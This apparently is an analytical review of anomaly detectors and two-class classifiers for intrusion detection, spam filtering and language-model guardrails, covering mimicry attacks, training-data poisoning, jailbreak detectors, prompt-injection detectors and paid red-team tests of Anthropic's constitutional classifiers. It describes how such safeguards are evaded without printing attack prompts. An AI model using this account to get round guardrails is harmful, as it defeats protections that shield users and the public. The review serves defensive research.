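Anomaly detection may be more useful earlier, while an attacker is still probing the classifier. An attacker who cannot see the model may send it thousands of queries and train a copy on the outputs. If the attacker lacks legitimate data, these queries tend to look unusual. Miller and colleagues report detecting one such series of queries to a handwritten-digit classifier, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, before the attacker's copy was accurate enough to help plan an attack. They acknowledge that detection is impractical if catching attacks means rejecting too many legitimate inputs.

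### Attackers who imitate legitimate behaviour

Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that an attacker can evade an anomaly detector by making an attack look normal. They studied a detector that monitors a program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. It learns which short sequences of requests occur during normal use and later counts any new ones. A typical attack produces many new sequences.

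Wagner and Soto created what they called a mimicry attack by adding harmless requests to an existing attack until it raised no alarm. Nearly every kind of request could serve as padding. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can estimate its record of normal behaviour. The second assumption is reasonable because the same version of a program behaves similarly on different computers, so an attacker can study it elsewhere. A defender therefore cannot count on keeping the distribution of legitimate data secret.

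Legitimate behaviour was also easy to imitate because the detector's model left out important details. It recorded that a program opened a file but not which file, so opening an ordinary library looked the same as opening the password file. Later detectors modelled such details too, which makes imitation harder. But Biggio and Roli point out that better modelling can't help when an attack has the same features as a legitimate input. No learning algorithm can tell the two apart, so the defender needs features that are harder to imitate.

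The need to do harm also limits how closely attackers can imitate legitimate data. *PDF-Malware* (2021) reports that adding objects to malicious PDF files got them past a two-class neural network more than 98% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because added objects usually leave a file's behaviour unchanged. Attacks that are also allowed to remove content can look more successful than they are, because the removal may destroy the malware.

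*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) shows how much measured robustness can depend on whether an attack must produce a real PDF file that is still malicious. An attack that changed a file's features without restriction reduced the average robust accuracy of several neural networks to 0.62%. Their robust accuracy was 35.23% when the altered features were turned back into real PDF files, and 94.25% when an attack counted as successful only if the file was still malicious.

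The researchers also tested monotonic classifiers, whose malicious score can never fall when a file gains content, so adding objects alone cannot get a detected file past them. These classifiers had 0% robust accuracy on the altered features but 100% when the files had to remain malicious, because every successful attack had deleted the exploit. Monotonicity is another way to place the boundary well without a density model, using knowledge of which changes are easy for an attacker. The 94.25% and 100% figures may still be too high, because an attack designed to preserve the exploit would waste fewer attempts.

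### The effect of rare attacks

Most inputs to an intrusion detector are legitimate, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are legitimate. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are real. By Bayes' rule, the share of real alarms is

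πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

Axelsson used more demanding assumptions for a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so π is 0.00002. Even with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, only about two-thirds of alarms are real. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, factories and ships which suggests that most people would already distrust an alarm system if half its alarms were false.

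The arithmetic applies equally to two-class classifiers, so it favours the detector that catches more attacks at a very low false alarm rate, whichever strategy it uses. In Biggio and colleagues' spam test without attacks, the two-class classifier clearly did better by this measure than the one-class detectors.

Adding an anomaly detector as a second line of defence can also make each alarm less reliable. Suppose two detectors each have the rates in the example above and make independent errors. If either can raise an alarm, they catch 99.75% of attacks but also flag almost 4% of legitimate inputs. The share of alarms that are real attacks falls from 4.5% to 2.5%.

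Waiting for more evidence before acting on an alarm can help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the example, a second independent alarm about the same user would raise the probability of an attack from 4.5% to 69%. But alarms about one person are rarely independent, because an honest user with unusual habits is likely to trigger the same detector repeatedly. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

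False alarms are less of a problem in spam filtering because spam is common. About two-thirds of the emails in the collection that Biggio and colleagues drew on were spam. At that rate, if a filter caught 95% of spam and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate emails, 99% of the emails it flagged would be spam. Results on such a collection are therefore weak evidence of how useful the same method would be for detecting rare intrusions.

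### When legitimate behaviour changes

Biggio and colleagues assume that attackers can change malicious data in any way but that the distribution of legitimate data stays the same. In practice, legitimate behaviour also drifts, as people change jobs, install new programs and write about new subjects. An anomaly detector may then flag normal activity.

Drift in legitimate data can hurt a one-class detector while helping a two-class classifier. In the one-dimensional example, moving the legitimate mean from 0 to −1, away from the malicious data, raises the density test's false alarm rate from 0.3% to 2.3% but lowers the two-class classifier's rate, with its boundary at 2, from 2.3% to 0.1%. Drift towards the malicious data raises both rates. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks, the density test's rise in false alarms cuts the share of alarms that are real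 attacks from 24% to 4%.

Barni and colleagues found a similar difference when they compressed photographs, an ordinary change that the detectors had not been trained on. In the resizing task, at the strongest compression tested, the two-class classifier was 90% accurate and the one-class model of unedited photographs only 71%. The combined system nearly matched the two-class classifier, at 88%. With random noise, the one-class model was again less accurate than the two-class classifier at low levels, but it was more accurate at the highest level, at 82% compared with 74%.

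The usual response to drift is to retrain the detector on recent data, which gives attackers another way to undermine it. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to treat his activity as normal. Biggio and Roli describe research that did this to a detector of unusual network traffic by adding misleading traffic to its training data. Two-class classifiers are also vulnerable: in another study they cite, researchers sent spam full of innocent words to a spam filter, which then learned to block legitimate emails.

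*Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) examined why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. The reasons it gave included the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, and the difficulty of telling an operator what an alarm means. It also argued that machine learning is better at finding more examples of what it has already seen than at recognising something new. This favours training on known attacks, although such training does not help against an attack that resembles none of them.

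These problems arise mainly with ordinary traffic. They explain why operators avoided anomaly detectors, but they don't show that attackers could evade anomaly detectors more easily than other detectors. Operational records are also a poor guide to evasion because they omit attacks that went unnoticed. In laboratory tests, researchers can count every attack and give the attacker full knowledge, but they fix the legitimate data in advance and often make attacks far more common than they are in practice. A fair comparison would run both kinds of detector on the same live traffic for months, at the same false alarm rate, while a hired team of attackers adapted to each.

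## Comparisons of guardrails for language models

A guardrail is a program that screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful material. It is a second line of defence, since companies also train the models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers try to get past both with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

Guardrail builders have much the same choice as spam filter builders. A guard classifier is a two-class classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts, while a one-class detector is trained only on harmless ones. The attacker can submit any text, which favours the one-class detector, but harmful requests can be worded normally, which favours the guard classifier.

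### A detector trained only on safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly et al.) presents T3, a detector that compares the embedding of each new prompt with the embeddings of a reference set of safe prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

1. Three embedding models each turn the prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length 1.
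2. For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test.
3. T3 computes four measures. Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and otherwise 0. Density is proportional to the number of reference balls that contain the prompt. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball. Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and otherwise 0.
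4. The prompt now has twelve numbers, four for each embedding model. A one-class model fitted to the twelve numbers of safe prompts scores how unusual they are.

Ganguly and colleagues tried two one-class models: a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped clusters) and a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. As in the spam filter of Biggio and colleagues, a few scores are much easier to model than the whole input, and a density model of the whole input could run into the likelihood paradox.

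Some theory supports the four measures. If the new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, the average precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, the average precision of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α. These results describe averages, so a harmful prompt whose embedding falls among those of safe prompts can still have normal values.

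### Strong and weak results

The main tests used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections as training data. The main measure was FPR@95, which Ganguly and colleagues define as the share of safe prompts a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The table gives T3's FPR@95 with each one-class model, and the lowest FPR@95 among the guard classifiers and commercial moderation services in the same tests.

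| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best guard classifier or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 53.6% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts that resemble safe ones) | 81.4% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

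The FPR@95 figures don't quite fit the stated definition. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, T3 scored 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, it scored 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but again no whole number of the safe ones. The figures are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. Lower is better under either definition, so the comparisons between detectors still hold. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the 15.8% on AdvBench means that 0.6% of alarms are real under the stated definition, or 1.7% under the other.

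On OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold improvement for T3 over DuoGuard, a guard classifier with an FPR@95 of 75.2%, but the improvement over the best alternative in the table is about 26-fold. On XSTest, T3 did worse than DuoGuard, with an AUROC of 0.58 using the one-class SVM and 0.68 using the Gaussian mixture, compared with DuoGuard's 0.84.

One likely reason for this pattern is that the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Those collections consist mainly of questions and instructions, so a detector can recognise an offensive social media post partly because it is a social media post. The harmful prompts in HarmBench and XSTest are also questions and instructions, and differ from safe ones mainly in what the user requests. The same problem affects T3's AUROC of 0.996 on coding requests that break a usage policy. A detector that flagged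 every unusual coding request, harmful or not, might score just as well.

T3's results also depend on the other prompts in the test. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with safe reference prompts at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k were 1. A harmful prompt at 6 lies outside every reference ball, so its precision and density are 0. If the nearest other test prompt is a similar attack at 6.5, the harmful prompt's own ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts, so its recall and coverage are also 0. If the nearest other test prompt is instead a legitimate one at 1.5, the ball has a radius of 4.5 and contains two of the four reference prompts, so the same harmful prompt has a recall of 0.5 and a coverage of 1.

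Much of T3's performance comes from recall and coverage. On four benchmarks, its FPR@95 was at most 1.6% with all four measures but between 21% and 35% with precision and density alone. These results may not hold in live traffic, where attacks are rare, because benchmarks contain many similar harmful prompts. Performance also depends on the embedding model. The one-class SVM's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% with a larger embedding model.

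### When safe and harmful text overlap

T3 failed on hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset of response pairs from which people chose the better one. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

They attribute the result to the data. The chosen responses already contain a lot of profanity, and the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word. Their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A model of such "safe" text therefore includes patterns it should flag. This explanation is fair, but the test is also harsh, because a rejected response may be only less helpful, not unsafe.

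The explanation doesn't obviously cover the weak results on HarmBench and XSTest, where the training data was the general collection of safe prompts. The main text lists three sources for that collection, but an appendix adds hh-rlhf as a fourth and lists equal shares for all four. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the "safe" training data came from hh-rlhf, which Ganguly and colleagues consider unsuitable, and cleaner data might improve the results. Ganguly and colleagues also suggest using T3 to screen out unusual prompts and leaving borderline cases to a system that can reason about intent.

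To test the objection that attackers can imitate legitimate data, Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on 46 harmful requests disguised as a student's questions. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98, so the disguise did not make these prompts look typical. But the prompts' designers wanted to fool language models, not T3. Ganguly and colleagues report no adaptive attack on T3, so it is unknown how well T3 resists an attacker who knows how it works.

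T3 takes little computation. When it checked a model's output about every 20 words, it added 1.5% to the time needed to answer 500 prompts and 6.0% to the time for 5,000. The language model in this test was very small, so T3 should add a smaller percentage for a large one on the same hardware.

### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

A one-class detector cannot distinguish unusual inputs that are malicious from those that reflect a legitimate user's new interest. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for models that accept images as well as text. It examines JailDAM, a 2025 detector that models harmless inputs with an autoencoder.

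In the original test, all the harmless inputs came from one collection and the jailbreaks came from others, which makes detection easy. Hua and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.994 just by measuring how far an input's internal features in the guarded model were from those of the harmless training inputs, adjusting for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

JailDAM did worse when the test also included harmless inputs of kinds it had not trained on, such as questions about medical images. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71, and the share of its alarms that were real fell from 95% to 57%. Adding harmless inputs to any test would lower the share of real alarms somewhat, but AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks. The detector still caught about 95% of attacks, so the main problem was false alarms.

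The closest equivalent test of T3 used OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that guardrails often block by mistake. T3's FPR@95 was 22.2% with the Gaussian mixture, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta. But for this test, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the test prompts resembled its training data.

Hua and colleagues' remedy is to model malicious inputs as well. They take the guarded model's internal features from a middle layer, just before it starts to answer, and train a small network to reduce them to 256 numbers that separate harmless inputs from malicious ones. The suspicion score is then

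s(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless cluster) − (distance to the nearest malicious cluster)

A question about a medical image may be far from the harmless training data, but it is also far from known attacks, so its score stays low. Hua and colleagues show that this kind of score approximates log( p(x|malicious) / p(x|harmless) ), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

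The test data mixed harmless and malicious inputs from many sources and included a type of jailbreak left out of training. The table gives results for LLaVA, one of the guarded models. One version of the method measures distance to clusters, and another measures distance to the 50th nearest harmless and malicious examples.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.79 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
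| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for malicious inputs | 0.92 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive score, clusters | 0.99 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive score, nearest examples | 0.98 | 94.1% | 10.1% |

Adding a model of malicious inputs clearly helps, even when the rest of JailDAM stays the same. False alarm rates are still far too high for public use. Hua and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for such use, which would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The extra computation takes only 4.0% to 5.5% of the time the guarded model needs to read the input.

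A contrastive detector can accept inputs that are unlike any legitimate data, which a one-class detector would reject. In the one-dimensional example, with legitimate data around 0 and malicious data around 4, the contrastive score is |x| − |x − 4|. At −6 the score is −4, the same as at 0, so the detector accepts the input. Something similar happened with jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. The contrastive detectors missed these jailbreaks when the training data contained no examples of them, but improved greatly after training on five to ten.

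Guard classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar harmless inputs. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text from a user or a web page meant to override a model's instructions. One detector, trained on both attacks and harmless prompts, was almost perfect on test data similar to its training data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that Shire and Kim selected from public collections.

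Changing the threshold did not give any of the detectors they trained both high overall accuracy and a false alarm rate below 10% on these prompts. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts, but not on prompts from public collections. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rate would be lower in ordinary use. Even so, the weakness that Hua and colleagues found in JailDAM is partly a general problem with unfamiliar data and is not limited to one-class detectors.

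### How guard classifiers age

Critics of training on attacks predict that a guard classifier will miss attacks that appear after its training. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a guard classifier on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

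Piet and colleagues recovered nearly all of the loss by retraining the classifier each week on new prompts that it had labelled itself. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining with correct human labels also gave 99.7%. The classifier's own labels were good enough because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's classifier could still detect most of the next week's attacks.

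Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked only when the first classifier was good. When the first classifier trained on one week of data instead of a month, retraining on its own labels gave 97.3% detection at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while human labels gave 99.8%. To save computation, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining on only the half of the data the classifier was least certain about. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this gave 97.8% detection, slightly worse than the 98.0% without retraining.

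The data probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates. Piet and colleagues sampled the templates at random, weighted by their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website, and combined them with different harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who did adapt could try to corrupt the weekly retraining, as researchers have done with a spam filter.

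Sudden changes were much harder for the retrained classifier. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak absent from its training data. Among those that produced a harmful answer, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. This strongly supports the premise that training on attacks repairs the boundary only near those attacks.

Piet and colleagues detect such attacks without modelling legitimate prompts, by testing a prompt's effect rather than its appearance. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, their monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it contains, combines it with ten other harmful requests and tries them on a small language model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks of the two new kinds. On the main dataset, it caught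 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the monitor needs a harmful answer first, it is better suited to discovering new jailbreaks than to blocking them.

The study did not include a one-class detector, which might have held up better over time because it doesn't depend on known attacks. However, drift in legitimate prompts could have caused more false alarms.

### Anthropic's classifiers under paid attack

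The most thorough tests of guard classifiers against human attackers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates training examples of both, which the researchers vary with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. One classifier trained on these examples screens prompts, and another checks the guarded model's answer as it is generated and can stop it at any point.

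These are two-class classifiers, but they also depend on a description of legitimate data. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for avoiding unnecessary refusals. For chemical weapons, for example, it includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The classifiers use the list to place the decision boundary, not to reject whatever is unfamiliar.

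Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, this first version of the guardrail refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

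A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of artificial jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. The paid attackers tested only the first version, so their failure is not direct evidence that the later version is equally robust.

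*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tests more practical versions in a similar way. Its "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless by itself. To save computation, a smaller classifier can screen every exchange first and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal values that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

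The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute compared with the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
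| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a linear probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is impressive, though the percentages compare the guardrails with one another, not with the guarded model. The final version's refusal rate is also very low, at 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the difference.

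The evidence that the final version is more robust than the older design is weaker. If both were equally easy to break, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but there would still be a 12% chance of finding at most one. Paid attackers may also miss weaknesses that others find. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

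These tests are still much more demanding than the fixed benchmarks for T3, because people could adapt their approach to the system's responses. The classifiers also have a narrower task than a guardrail against every kind of harm. Few ordinary conversations come near the subject of weapons of mass destruction, so a low refusal rate is easier to achieve.

### Testing traffic in batches

Adaptive attackers have defeated many published guardrails, including some of the strongest ones that examine each prompt separately. A 2026 proposal, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, instead examines many prompts together. It compares the guarded model's internal values for a batch of traffic with those for a reference set free of attacks, and tests whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. This is the strategy of modelling legitimate data,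 applied to a whole batch, so the test needs no examples of attacks. It also identifies which internal features differ, which may help an analyst find the cause.

A defender can detect a difference across a batch of prompts that is too small to detect in any single prompt. Suppose some measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in legitimate traffic, and attacks raise it by 0.5 on average. The measurement from one prompt is almost no evidence of an attack, but the average over 100 attacks has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the shift is five standard deviations and easy to detect.

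Attacks are hard to detect in real traffic because they make up only a small part of it. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the average shifts by 0.005, and the defender needs a million prompts for that shift to reach five standard deviations. A test that looks for the most informative features could need far fewer, and the proposal reports detecting jailbreaks significantly better than standard tests of this type. Grouping prompts by user would also help, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

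Drift is a problem for batch tests too. A school holiday or a new product could make a batch differ from last month's reference set even without an attack. The defender then needs a new, attack-free reference set.
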